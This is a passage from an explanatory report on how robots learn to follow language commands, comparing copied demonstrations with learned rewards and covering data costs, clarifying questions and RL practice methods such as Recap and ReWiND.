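| Go to all six objects, red before blue and blue before green | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Go to a red, a blue and a green object in that order, avoiding triangles | 95% | 9% | 10% |
| Pick up three balls in order, but never a box (3D rooms) | 56% | 18% | 16% |

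This is a poor test of cloning, because the cloned policy copied the behaviour in a general dataset instead of demonstrations of each task. Experts also wrote the reward machines for these runs, though in a separate check the language model wrote a correct one in 114 of 120 attempts.

The comparison with GVL is more informative, because it shows that the VLM could judge progress well once it no longer had to work out what the robot had already done. GVL shuffles the images, so the VLM couldn't tell this from a single one. On "reach a triangle, then reach a circle", the correlation between its scores and the true order of the images was 0.54. The correlation rose to 0.88 when the researchers coloured visited objects yellow, and to 0.99 when they split the recording where the robot reached the triangle and had the VLM score the parts separately.

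The method depends on recognising each event reliably. On a task of closing a drawer and a window and then locking them, success was 53% with the VLM's labels and 97% with correct ones. Reward machines also have a fixed number of stages, so they can't keep an unlimited count. They can express "visit the shop twice", but they can express "bring back as many cups as you took away" only if there is a maximum number of cups.

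### What a request reveals about preferences

All these methods assume that the command contains the whole task. That was true of the template commands in Fu and colleagues' 2019 experiment, but people often reveal more than they ask for. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who tells a booking assistant, "I'd like the JetBlue flight," when that flight is expensive. From the choice alone, the assistant might conclude that the customer likes expensive flights, but the wording suggests that the airline mattered more.

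Their model assumes that a speaker has two aims, to get the right flight now and to describe what they like. The probability of an utterance u from someone with preferences θ, when the available options are M, is

p(u | θ, M) = α p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) p_reward(u | θ)

The first term is high if u would lead a listener to the best available option, and the second is high if u describes the speaker's preferences. The number α sets the balance between them. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each set of preferences.

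Suppose the customer either likes JetBlue or likes expensive flights, and both are equally likely beforehand. "The JetBlue flight" refers to the same flight in either case, so let the first term be 0.5 for both. A customer who likes JetBlue is much more likely to describe the flight that way, say with probability 0.8 against 0.1. With α = 0.5, the totals are 0.65 and 0.30, so the probability that the customer likes JetBlue is 0.65/0.95, or 68%. The choice of flight alone would have left it at 50%.

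Lin and colleagues tested the model on a game in which one person had secret preferences over eight features of flights, such as price and airline, and another person had to book flights for the first. They collected 2,568 utterances from 813 games. The model then had to pick the best flight from new sets of three without further instructions, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

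| What the model learned from | Accuracy on new sets |
|---|---|
| Only the flight that the words picked out | 52.8% |
| Only the words as a description of preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

The first row represents the approach of Fu and colleagues and of MacGlashan and colleagues, which loses any information in the wording beyond the action. Combining the words with the choices improved on the words alone by only 1.3 points. The words helped most at the start of a game, while the choices became more useful later, because people kept mentioning the same few features. The test used the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, so ordinary conversations would probably be harder.

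### When instructions beat descriptions

A speaker can also choose between telling a robot what to do and telling it what is valuable. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) studied this choice with a mushroom-picking game, in which the value of nine kinds of mushroom depends on their colour and pattern. An instruction names a mushroom to pick, such as the spotted red one, so it gives part of a policy. A description gives the value of one feature, such as −2 for blue, so it gives part of a reward function.

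The better choice depends on how long the listener will have to act alone. If the listener will visit H patches of mushrooms, the usefulness of an utterance is

U = (1/H) × value in the current patch + (1 − 1/H) × average value in future patches

With H = 1, only the current patch counts, and it is hard to do better than naming its best mushroom. With H = 4, future patches make up three quarters of the total. Each patch has three of the nine kinds of mushroom, so any one kind appears in only a third of patches. In the others, a listener who takes the instruction literally has to guess. A fact about blue mushrooms, however, is useful in any patch that has both blue and non-blue ones.

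In the experiment, 99 people each advised 28 imaginary tourists, choosing from menus of instructions and descriptions. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting two or four. The researchers used the 2,772 utterances to train simulated listeners. A listener that took the utterances literally earned an average of 0.79 per future patch. Another earned 0.94 by also inferring how far ahead the speaker was thinking. It treated an instruction as a sign that the speaker cared mainly about the current patch, and generalised from it cautiously.

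The advice also helped reinforcement learners lose fewer points while learning. Over 25 choices, a learner without advice scored 12.1 points below one that always chose the best mushroom. The gap was 10.2 points for the literal listener and 9.6 for the more sophisticated one.

This supports using actions for closely supervised robots and rewards for robots that work alone, though the setting was very simple. Each choice was a single step with no planning, and the listener already knew what every word meant. People talking freely also mix the two forms. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), an earlier study with free-form language, a model that accounted for what speakers implied performed nearly as well as people.

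### Ambiguous references

When several mugs are on the table, "give me the mug" is ambiguous, and neither an action nor a reward can resolve the ambiguity. If two Starbucks branches on the map have the same description, Lang2LTL picks one at random. Many VLAs would also act without asking which object the person means, and the wording of a command has little effect on some of them.

A robot may be able to resolve some of the uncertainty by itself. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026), the robot moves to get a better view and asks a question only if the user's intention is still unclear. In *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026), the robot responds to hints such as "I'm thirsty" by working out which objects would help, such as cups and drinks.

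A robot that may need to ask for help has to decide when to do so. KnowNo, a 2023 system, has a language model propose several actions and keeps enough of them to include the right one with a chosen level of confidence. If only one action is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help.

The robot also has to decide what to ask. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) chooses the feature that is expected to reduce the uncertainty most. Suppose there are four books: two red, one white and one black. Before the question, the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. After a question about colour, there is a 50% chance that two red books remain (1 bit) and a 50% chance that only one book remains (0 bits). The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the expected gain is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. If all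 the titles are different, asking for the title gains the full 2 bits, and if the books are all the same size, asking about size gains nothing.

When features tie, the system picks the one that people find easiest to remember, according to a survey of 1,200 people. Text and colour usually ranked high, and size ranked last. After one question, the system identified the right object 88.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% when a VLM worded its own question. The test left out objects that the VLM had failed to detect and used only scenes where one good question was enough, so a robot in a real home would probably do worse.

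Training a robot to act can make it stop asking clarifying questions. In *Ask-to-Clarify*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first trained a VLM on 1,150 dialogues about ambiguous commands, then trained the system to move a robot arm. If the second stage changed the VLM, even partly, the robot stopped asking questions altogether. They solved this by freezing the VLM and training only the parts that produce movements.

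The resulting robot succeeded in 82.7% of 220 attempts at 11 tasks, starting from vague commands such as "put the fruit on the plate". The VLA π0 succeeded in 79.1% when given clear commands from the start. The difference is only about eight attempts, which suggests that asking for clarification reduced the robot's success rate little or not at all. But the robot's training dialogues covered the same four types of task as the test, so the results don't show how well it would recognise an unfamiliar kind of ambiguity.

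## What data and specification does each approach need?

Robots that copy actions need many demonstrations, which people have to record before the robot starts work. Reward grounding can need fewer, but someone has to define or check what counts as success, and the robot has to plan or practise once it has the command. The table compares copying actions, inferring rewards with IRL, and getting rewards from a pretrained model.

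| Cost | Copying actions | Reward from IRL | Reward from a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Thousands of hours for a general model, then often an hour or more per new task | Ten per task in the 2019 experiment | None per command, but the model's own training uses large collections |
| Language labels | One per recording or stage | One per task | Commands matched to scored videos |
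| Hand-designed parts | Few | A list of tests in symbolic systems | A scoring scale, a prompt or a program |
| Knowledge of the dynamics | None | Maps of the training environments, for exact IRL | None for scoring |
| Failure examples | None for plain copying | None | Usually many, real or made up |
| Robot trials after the command | None if the policy generalises | None with a map and a planner, otherwise many | Tens of minutes or more per task |
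| Human supervision of trials | None, unless people collect corrections | Resets, if the robot practises | Resets, and sometimes scores or corrections |

### Recording demonstrations

Engineers usually record demonstrations by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task. The recordings suit the robot because they contain only movements it can make, but they are expensive. Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that every hour of recording ties up a robot and an operator. Operators often can't feel what the gripper is touching, and apparently only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

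Research groups first reached a large scale by pooling their recordings. Open X-Embodiment, released in 2023, has about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) describes it as hard to use because the quality varies widely and the information about commands and actions is unreliable. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) kept only three parts of it, about 600 hours. Data collected more consistently can be more useful. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) presents over a million demonstrations that all went through the same collection process. Policies pretrained on them did 30% better on average than policies pretrained on Open X-Embodiment.

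The largest datasets now contain little or no robot data. Companies record people who hold a gripper like a robot's or wear cameras and sensors. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* used handheld grippers, and Generalist's *GEN-1* used wearable devices. In November 2026 Nvidia published part of Human-1M, a collection of first-person video with head and hand tracking (O'Shei, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, 2026).

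| Dataset | Year | Size | Who or what made the movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 2023 | About 1 million demonstrations | 22 types of robot |
| DROID | 2024 | 95,000 demonstrations, 500 hours | One type of robot arm, in 86 places |
| AgiBot World | 2025 | Over 1 million demonstrations, about 3,000 hours | Two-armed robots costing $30,000 each |
| ABC-130K | 2026 | 134,806 demonstrations, 3,553 hours | Cheaper two-armed robots |
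| Xiaomi's pretraining data | 2026 | Over 100,000 hours | People with handheld grippers |
| Generalist's pretraining data | 2026 | Over 500,000 hours | People wearing recording devices |
| Human-1M | 2026 | 1 million hours, of which 100,000 are public | People with tracked heads and hands |

Assuming a working year of 1,800 hours, ABC-130K took at least two person-years to record, and Generalist's dataset took about 280 person-years. *Egocentric-100K*, an open collection of 100,405 hours of first-person video of manual labour, has about seven hours per worker, which implies roughly 14,000 workers.

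Few companies disclose what they pay for data. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that the robot maker has paid $15 million to people who uploaded more than 16 million videos of everyday tasks, or a little under a dollar per video. Figure plans to spend over $1 billion on data and computing in twelve months. Preparing footage for training may cost more than filming it. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* cites an unnamed expert's estimate that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to film and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare, though this second-hand estimate is only a rough guide.

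Video of people also doesn't record the forces in a robot's joints or the limits of its wrist, O'Shei notes, so engineers have to convert human movements into ones the robot can make. According to EconoTimes, the EgoScale project reported gains from human video but still needed matched recordings of people and robots, followed by more training on robot data.

### How much more data helps

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* directly tests whether success rises with the amount of pretraining data. The engineers pretrained copies of one model on different shares of 20,000 hours of handheld recordings, then trained every copy on the same robot data. They tested the robots on four tidying and packing jobs in new places with new objects.

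| Pretraining recordings | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours raised the success rate by 27 percentage points. The last 10,000, which doubled the total, raised it by 6, cutting failures by about a fifth, from 31% to 25%. If each further doubling cut failures by the same proportion, reaching 90% success would take nearly 400,000 hours, though this is a rough extrapolation from two points. Using a model four times as large raised success from 61% to 79% with the same 20,000 hours.

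Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes a similar pattern with a formula:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the amount of pretraining data, and L is the model's error in predicting a demonstrator's next actions after further training on a particular kind of task. D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. If α were 0.1, doubling the data would lower the error by about 7%.

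A lower prediction error doesn't always mean a more successful robot. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) trained a cheap home-built arm to put a cube in a tray. As training went on, its error on demonstrations outside the training set rose from 0.26 to 0.30, normally a sign that a model is getting worse. Over the same period, the arm went from reaching for the cube without grasping it to completing the task.

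Pretraining can greatly reduce the robot data needed for each new task. Generalist pretrained GEN-1 without any robot data, then trained it on about an hour of robot data per task. On three tasks (servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones), success averaged 19% without pretraining, 64% with GEN-0 and 99% with GEN-1. GEN-1 had almost twice as much pretraining data as GEN-0, but it also had better algorithms and practiced using RL, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra data contributed.

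The content of the recordings matters as well as their length. In a panel discussion reported in Huxiu's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), Peng Pai, a co-founder of the Chinese company Coowa, said that a hundred kilometres of driving on an empty road might teach a model almost nothing, while a single plastic bag at a busy market junction could reveal a weakness in how the system detects soft obstacles.

For a robot with one fixed job, however, less variety can be better. Telrandhe and Sharma first trained their arm on 51 demonstrations spread over a wide area of the table, and it succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts. With 43 demonstrations concentrated in a small area, it succeeded in all 10 attempts there. This is consistent with the finding that π0.7 needed varied data, because π0.7 had to do new tasks and this arm did not.

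### Reducing the cost of labels

Recordings can teach a robot to follow commands only if they have some link to language. One way to reduce the effort this takes is to record first and write the command afterwards, as with the forklift videos in 2011. LOReL, a 2021 system by Nair and colleagues, also removed the need to steer the robot, because it learned from random motion that people described afterwards. The classifier's positive examples were recordings paired with their own descriptions, and its negative examples were recordings paired with descriptions of something else.

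The drawback is that random motion produces only simple results. An arm may knock a drawer open by chance, but it will almost never fold a shirt.

VLMs can now write the descriptions. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a system that cut the handheld recordings into clips of equal length and had a VLM describe how the grippers and objects moved in each. Labelling all 100,000 hours took about two weeks. People don't phrase commands like these descriptions, so the engineers then trained the model on about 10,000 hours of recordings paired with ordinary commands, including more than 7,200 hours from the company's own robots. People still divided the robot recordings into stages.

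GRIF, which He and Myers (2023) explain in *Goal representations for instruction following*, needs labels for only some of its recordings because it also learns from goal images. Any image from late in a recording can serve as the goal for the movements before it, so a policy can learn to reach goals without any words. The labelled recordings then connect words to goals:

1. One network turns the starting and goal images into a list of numbers, and another turns the command into a list of the same length.
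2. Training on labelled recordings makes the two lists similar when they describe the same task and different when they don't.
3. A single policy learns to predict the demonstrator's actions from either list. Unlabelled recordings train it through the image list only.
4. When a person gives a command, the policy uses the command's list in place of the one from the images.

The loss in step 2 has the form

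L = −log (exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ))

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the change shown in recording i and command j. Suppose the right command scores 2 and two wrong ones score 1 and 0. The right command then gets a probability of 67%, and the loss is 0.41. Training lowers the loss by raising the first score or lowering the others.

At first, this taught the networks to match commands with scenes instead of tasks, much like the VLAs that ignored changed commands. He and Myers fixed this by taking up to half of the wrong commands from other recordings of the same scene.

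GRIF was trained on 7,000 labelled recordings and 47,000 unlabelled ones, so only 13% needed a label. In a test of 15 tasks on a real robot, a policy trained on the labelled recordings alone completed none of the tasks, mainly because it handled objects badly. GRIF generalised best of the methods compared. It is still action grounding, since it outputs movements. However, He and Myers say it is poorly suited to commands about how to do a task, such as "pour the water slowly". Goal-based rewards share this weakness.

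### Specifying what counts as success

Copying demonstrations requires little specification. Engineers choose how to represent the robot's movements and which recordings to keep, and the robot learns the rest from the demonstrations. Learning a reward function requires someone to provide the components of a definition of success, or a way to learn one.

Symbolic systems need a designer's list of true-or-false tests, and earlier ones often also needed commands labelled with the correct reward function. Williams, Gopalan and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*, removed the need for these labels. Their parser translates "go to the red chair" into a formula such as near(robot, red chair), which gives a reward of 1 when it is true. To collect training data, they showed crowdworkers three pairs of before-and-after pictures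 of the coloured rooms in Cleanup World. Each worker wrote one command that would produce the change in all three. The parser then proposes formulas for the command and checks each formula y:

V(y) = 1 if y is false before and true after in every pair, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the command is "go near the block", and its only pair shows the robot moving next to a block in the blue room. The formula "the robot is in the blue room" also passes the check. A second pair with the block in another room would rule that formula out. This is why accuracy rose with the number of pairs per command. The F1 score, which combines how often the parser's answers are right with how many commands it gets right, was 0.71 with one pair, 0.75 with two and 0.82 with three.

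The best score came from 2,037 commands for 23 tasks, after the researchers removed 174 wrong or misleading ones by hand. With those left in, the score was 0.64, partly because the test data also contained bad commands.

The check needs no planner because it uses only the states before and after the task. In a small comparison with 50 training commands, training the parser took about 87 seconds, and it scored 0.72. A version that planned ten steps ahead to check every candidate formula took more than six hours and scored 0.67.

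The designers still had to write tests for colours, types of object, size and four spatial relations. They also supplied a starting dictionary that linked words such as "red" and "chair" to these tests, so the parser needed very little training data. After training on six sentences about a green room and a block, it could interpret "go to the blue room" because "blue" was in the dictionary.

Their tests could also miss part of a command's meaning. When Williams and colleagues told a real robot to get to the right of a block, they expected it to go around. The planner had it move the block instead, because that was quicker and the formula didn't require the block to stay where it was.

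Exact IRL needs maps of the training environments instead of a list of tests. Fu and colleagues used a planner to produce ten demonstrations for each of 1,004 training tasks, or 10,040 in total, though an appendix refers to ten per environment, which could mean fewer. If people had driven the robot for each of the 10,040 demonstrations, at a minute each, the recording would have taken about 167 hours. In real buildings, engineers would also have to map each training house and add a vision system to identify the objects.

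A pretrained reward model doesn't need the maps, but it has to be trained on scored examples. RoboReward used 45,072, many of them synthetic failures. Engineers can reuse a trained model for new commands, though they still have to check that it scores attempts at them correctly.

AI agents can now write much of the code that detects whether a robot has succeeded. In *From Pretraining to Proficiency* by Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), people watched a robot fail and wrote a short specification for each difficult stage of the task. Each specification covered when the stage starts, which movements the robot may adjust and by how much, and what counts as success. Coding agents (Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra) then wrote the programs that detect success and reset the scene. People checked the programs against labelled attempts, and the agents corrected the code.

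### Practice on a real robot

Su and colleagues kept practice short by starting with a π0.5 model fine-tuned on demonstrations of each task and having the robot practise only the stages where it often failed. A task's success rate is roughly the product of the success rates of its stages. If three stages succeed 98% of the time and a fourth only 40%, the whole task succeeds about 38% of the time. Raising the fourth to 80% doubles this to about 75%.

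After an average of tens of minutes of practice per task, the success rate rose from 32% to 61% on a two-armed robot and from 50% to 95% on a single arm. The practice time includes only the robot's attempts, not the original demonstrations or the work of specifying each stage.

The amount of human time a method needs can matter more than the amount of robot time. *BEE* (2026) describes a method that used 90 attempts for each of three real-world tasks. People recorded about 20 of these in advance as corrections. During the other 70, an operator watched and took over whenever the robot was about to make a mistake it couldn't recover from, so each hour of this practice also took an hour of a person's time.

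Su and colleagues compared their system with three earlier methods for practising on real robots. In all three, a person had to reset the scene, and in two a person also had to judge success. Their system scored its attempts and reset the scene automatically when sorting LEGO bricks and inserting a cable. When it inserted earbuds into a case, a person checked the scores and reset the scene if the robot couldn't.

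Robots can sometimes avoid human resets by practising two tasks that undo each other, such as putting a cube in a tray and taking it out. Telrandhe and Sharma cite an earlier project that trained a robot hand this way for more than 60 hours without a human reset. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) lists other options, including a learned policy for undoing the task and a second robot that resets the scene and gives the rewards.

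Even without resets, attempts have a cost. In a ten-minute trial with Telrandhe and Sharma's arm, failures took up 56% of the time that it spent on attempts. A failed attempt could last 48 seconds, while a success took 18 to 40. They propose choosing what to practise by subtracting the cost of each attempt from what the robot gains:

value = gain − (λ_t × seconds + λ_d × joint movement + λ_h × calls for help)

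The λs are prices that the operator sets. If robot time costs 1 cent a second and a call for help costs 50 cents, a failed 48-second attempt costs about as much as asking a person to reset the scene, not counting wear on the joints. A scheduler that uses these prices has not yet been tested on the arm. A simpler rule, which called a person after two failures in a row, saved nothing in 51 minutes of robot time, because an attempt straight after a failure was as likely to succeed as any other.

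### When each route is cheaper

Suppose a company wants its robots to follow C new commands in H new homes. It could record demonstrations or let the robots practise with a reward model. The inputs below are illustrative assumptions, and the comparison is in hours of human work.

- Both routes start from the same pretrained policy, which already succeeds occasionally at the new commands.
- Demonstrations take 2 hours per command in each home. Once the company has recorded them in 20 homes, the policy works in any further home.
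- The reward model takes 40 hours to check and correct, once. Practice then takes half an hour of human attention per command in each home.

The total costs are

copying = 2 × C × (H or 20, whichever is smaller)

reward = 40 + 0.5 × C × H

| Homes | Commands | Copying | Reward | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 42.5 | Copying |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 65 | Reward |
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 65 | Reward |
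| 10 | 50 | 1,000 | 290 | Reward |
| 100 | 5 | 200 | 290 | Copying |
| 100 | 50 | 2,000 | 2,540 | Copying |

For a small job, copying takes less work because checking the reward model isn't worth the effort. In up to 20 homes, learning a reward function takes less work once the number of commands multiplied by the number of homes reaches 27. With many homes, copying takes less work again, because the work it requires stops increasing after the twentieth home, while the reward approach needs more practice for every new home. With 50 commands, copying regains this advantage at 79 homes.

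The result for many homes depends heavily on two of the assumptions. If the policy needed demonstrations from 50 homes before it generalised, copying would take 5,000 hours in the last row, about twice as many as the reward route. If the robots could do most of their own resets and needed only six minutes of attention per command in each home, the reward route would take 540 hours.

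## Does combining the two remove their limits?

Combining the two removes some of their limits. A robot that first copies demonstrations and then practises for a reward can become much faster and more reliable than one that only copies. But practice usually helps only if the robot already succeeds sometimes, and in most of the best results people still judged the attempts or reset the scene. Most of these robots also practised one command at a time, so these results provide little evidence about whether practice makes a robot better at understanding language.

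### Copy first, then practise

The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Engineers train a policy on demonstrations paired with commands.
2. The robot attempts the tasks, and the system records every attempt, including the failures.
3. A person or a reward model scores the attempts against the command.
4. A value function, usually another neural network, learns to predict from any moment in a task how well the rest of the attempt will go. (Some methods skip this step.)
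5. Training makes the policy favour actions that turned out well, and the robot returns to step 2.

DQN failed in the simulated houses because a robot moving at random almost never reached the reward. Training on demonstrations first addresses this problem, since a policy that already succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts receives the reward often enough to learn from it.

Adding a reward addresses two weaknesses of copying demonstrations. Demonstrations rarely show how to recover from the robot's own mistakes, while recordings of its practice contain many of these mistakes, and the reward scores show which recoveries worked. Copying also doesn't train the robot to work faster than the demonstrators.

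The finished policy is still an example of action grounding, even though a reward helped to train it.

### Giving credit to single actions

A success score for a whole attempt doesn't show which of its thousands of actions helped. The advantage of an action is how much better things went after it than the value function had predicted. In Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, the formula is

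A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

V(o_t) is the value predicted at step t. The model, π∗0.6 from Physical Intelligence, loses 1 point per step until it finishes and receives a large penalty if it fails. During a successful attempt, the value is therefore minus the number of steps left. N is 50 steps, or one second of movement.

Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 more steps. If it predicts 900 a second (50 steps) later, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50, because the robot has saved a second. If the robot instead drops the cup and the prediction rises to 1,400, the advantage is −450.

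### Three ways to use the advantage

The first is to weight the training examples. The policy learns by copying, as before, but good actions count for more:

minimise over θ: −Σ exp(A / β) log π_θ(a | o, ℓ)

With β = 200, the action with an advantage of +50 has a weight of 1.28 and the one with −450 has 0.11, so the first counts about twelve times as much. Amin and colleagues object that this weighting nearly discards much of the data.

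The paper's own method, Recap, keeps all the data and conditions the policy on the advantage. During training, the input includes a short text label for whether the action's advantage was above a threshold, which was usually set so that about 40% of the practice data counted as positive. When the robot is working, the label is always "positive". Recap's label resembles the quality labels in the later π0.7, but it can change from moment to moment.

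Suppose a robot folding a shirt grips the collar half the time and a sleeve the other half. If 60% of the collar grips have a positive label and 20% of the sleeve grips do, then a policy told to act as if the label were positive will choose the collar with probability

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

Plain copying would leave it at 50%.

The third way is online RL, which updates the policy while the robots keep working. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a critic that scores a proposed chunk of actions for a given scene and command. Training uses the critic to find small changes to the movement that would raise the score, and shifts the policy toward them. A more common online method, PPO, adjusts the policy using fresh attempts. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that PPO often needs a lot of data and can be unstable for large VLAs, so some teams collect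 a batch of attempts and then retrain.

Amin and colleagues compared the three approaches on folding T-shirts and shorts, using the same practice data. Recap had by far the highest throughput (successes per hour). Weighting had a reasonable success rate but produced slower robots, and PPO did not perform well. The test put PPO at a disadvantage, because PPO is designed to collect new data every few updates.

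### Rewards for finishing the task

In the π∗0.6 experiments, people judged whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts an expert took over to correct mistakes. Recap always labels these corrections as positive, on the assumption that experts make good corrections.

After practice, throughput more than doubled when the robot made espresso or folded a varied set of laundry, and failures fell by about half. For espresso, the robot practised with 414 attempts on its own and 429 with corrections. When folding T-shirts and shorts, it rarely failed even before practice, but two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised throughput by 50%. Assembling boxes took more practice. Throughput fell after the first round of 960 attempts, then reached twice its starting level after the second.

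In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. The paper presents this as learning from RL alone, but its appendix lists 658 episodes with human corrections for the same test, so the corrections may account for some of the improvement.

Wang and colleagues trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 robots. Four tasks involved restocking shop shelves and fridges, where the robot had to pick out the product named in the command from among others. The other four, such as making tea or a cocktail, took three to five minutes each. The reward was 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and people took over when the robot needed correcting. Online practice lasted four hours, or about 60 robot-hours.

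| Training | Shop tasks, success rate | Long tasks, average step score |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84% | 0.68 |
| Copying successful practice attempts and corrections | 96% | 0.73 |
| RL on existing recordings, including failures | 97% | 0.79 |
| The same, then online practice | 99% | 0.91 |

In the shop tasks, which depend most on language, copying did almost as well as RL. The reward made a clear difference in the long tasks, where the robot has to connect an early action with a result several minutes later. The step score is more generous than a success rate, because it averages over the stages of a task and gives half credit for minor flaws. A robot that completed each of a task's seven stages 91% of the time would finish the whole task only about half the time.

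The highest later success rates come from *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), in which up to 96 two-armed robots practised. It uses no learned reward or value function. Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. When a robot failed, the system took three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt and searched all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained the policy more often on the actions taken in those moments.

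Across five tasks, such as folding clothes and packing a phone into its box, the average success rate was

- 36.3% after training on demonstrations,
- 81.0% after further training on human corrections,
- 97.3% after practice without corrections.

Each result comes from 120 attempts per task on two robots that had collected no training data. People steering the robots by hand succeeded about 81% of the time. Human corrections provided most of the improvement over demonstrations, and practice removed most of the remaining failures.

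The search for similar moments was essential. In a test with 16 robots packing phones, the starting policy succeeded 79.2% of the time. Training equally on all successful attempts lowered this to 64.2%, while the full method raised it to 86.7%. With only eight robots, practice made the policy worse at packing phones and at assembling a stool, perhaps because they had too few successes to learn from. With 96, success at packing phones reached 98.3%.

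### Rewards from a trained model

If people have to judge every attempt, practice remains expensive. ReWiND, the 2025 system by Zhang and colleagues, replaces part of that work with its progress model, R. The reward at each step is

r_t = R(o₁, …, o_t, ℓ) + (a bonus if the task is complete)

A person still decides when to give the bonus. The researchers considered giving it whenever the estimated progress passed a threshold, but the range of scores varied too much between new tasks.

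The model was trained on about five demonstrations of each task in a small set, along with recordings from Open X-Embodiment. Like Robometer, it learned about failure from videos played partly backwards. If a robot reaches for a cup in the first 60 frames of a 100-frame video, and the last 20 of those frames are then played in reverse, the target rises to 0.6 and falls back to 0.4. When trained without these clips, the model was worse at ranking failures, near misses and successes (its ranking had a correlation of 0.56 with the correct order, compared with 0.82 when the clips were included).

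In the real-robot tests, ReWiND raised success from 12% to 68%, while an earlier reward model, VLC, raised it only from 8% to 10%. The quality of the reward therefore mattered a great deal, even though a person was confirming successes.

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM, Qwen3-VL, to rate progress on an eleven-point scale from a single image, optionally with the first image for comparison. In simulation, they used these ratings as the reward for PPO, starting from a version of π0.5 that had already been trained to imitate demonstrations. Success rose from 55.6% to 58.9%, while training on the simulator's true reward gave 60.7%. These gains are too small to be sure of, since there was only one training run for each reward and success rates varied by two or three percentage points between repeated tests.

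Their tests on real robots are more convincing. For each of four tasks, the robot made 60 attempts, and the VLM scored up to ten images from each attempt. The system repeated the best attempts in the training data, cut off the moderately good ones shortly after their best moment, and discarded the rest. The policy was then trained to imitate what remained. This is a simple form of weighting that uses scores for whole attempts instead of advantages. Each policy had 60 test attempts per task.

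| Task | Before practice | Scored by the original Qwen3-VL | Scored by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue out of its box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The trained model helped with all four tasks, though the gains with the can and the drawer were only seven and nine attempts, which could be luck. The original VLM made the robot much worse at opening the drawer, so using a poor scorer can be worse than leaving the policy alone. There was no comparison with human scores, so it isn't clear how much better the robot could have done with the same 60 attempts.

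More recent systems also leave the scoring to models. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) used feedback from a world model (which predicts what will happen next) for RL, and average success on four real tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), a robot arm practised closing a drawer, picking up an apple and stacking a cube, while a VLM marked successes in place of a person pressing a key. People still took over when the arm needed help, but less often as it improved. When RoboReward supplied the reward instead, it often confused near misses with successes, and the arm did not reliably improve. RoboReward had worked better in its developers' own tests on a real arm.

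### Using the score during a task

A scorer can also help after training has finished, by choosing among the policy's proposals, as in the experiments by Kwok and colleagues:

a = the proposal with the highest Q(o, a, ℓ)

If each of five independent proposals has a 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and a scorer that never makes a mistake will pick a right one when it exists. But if the policy always reaches for the wrong object, all five proposals will be wrong. This may be why a scorer barely helped π0.5 with block stacking.

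The survey of progress rewards by Zhang and colleagues also lists monitoring and recovery from failure as uses. A robot could stop, try again or call a person when the predicted value suddenly falls. Amin and colleagues give an example where the value drops when the robot makes a mistake. In one failed attempt to make tea by Wang and colleagues' robot, the value stayed low after the robot stopped making progress. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such a warning would be correct.

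False alarms would add up. If a monitor checked a three-minute task once a second and wrongly reported a failure in 1% of checks, it would interrupt about 84% of the attempts that were going well, assuming independent errors. Waiting for several bad scores in a row would reduce false alarms, but the robot would react later to real failures.

Speed is another limit. Wu and colleagues' progress model took 0.36 seconds to score an image, in which time a robot running at 50 actions a second would take 18 actions. Another version, which compared two images and explained its choice, took about seven seconds. These speeds are fast enough for sorting recordings but too slow for reacting to sudden events, such as a cup falling.

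### When the policy and the scorer make the same mistake

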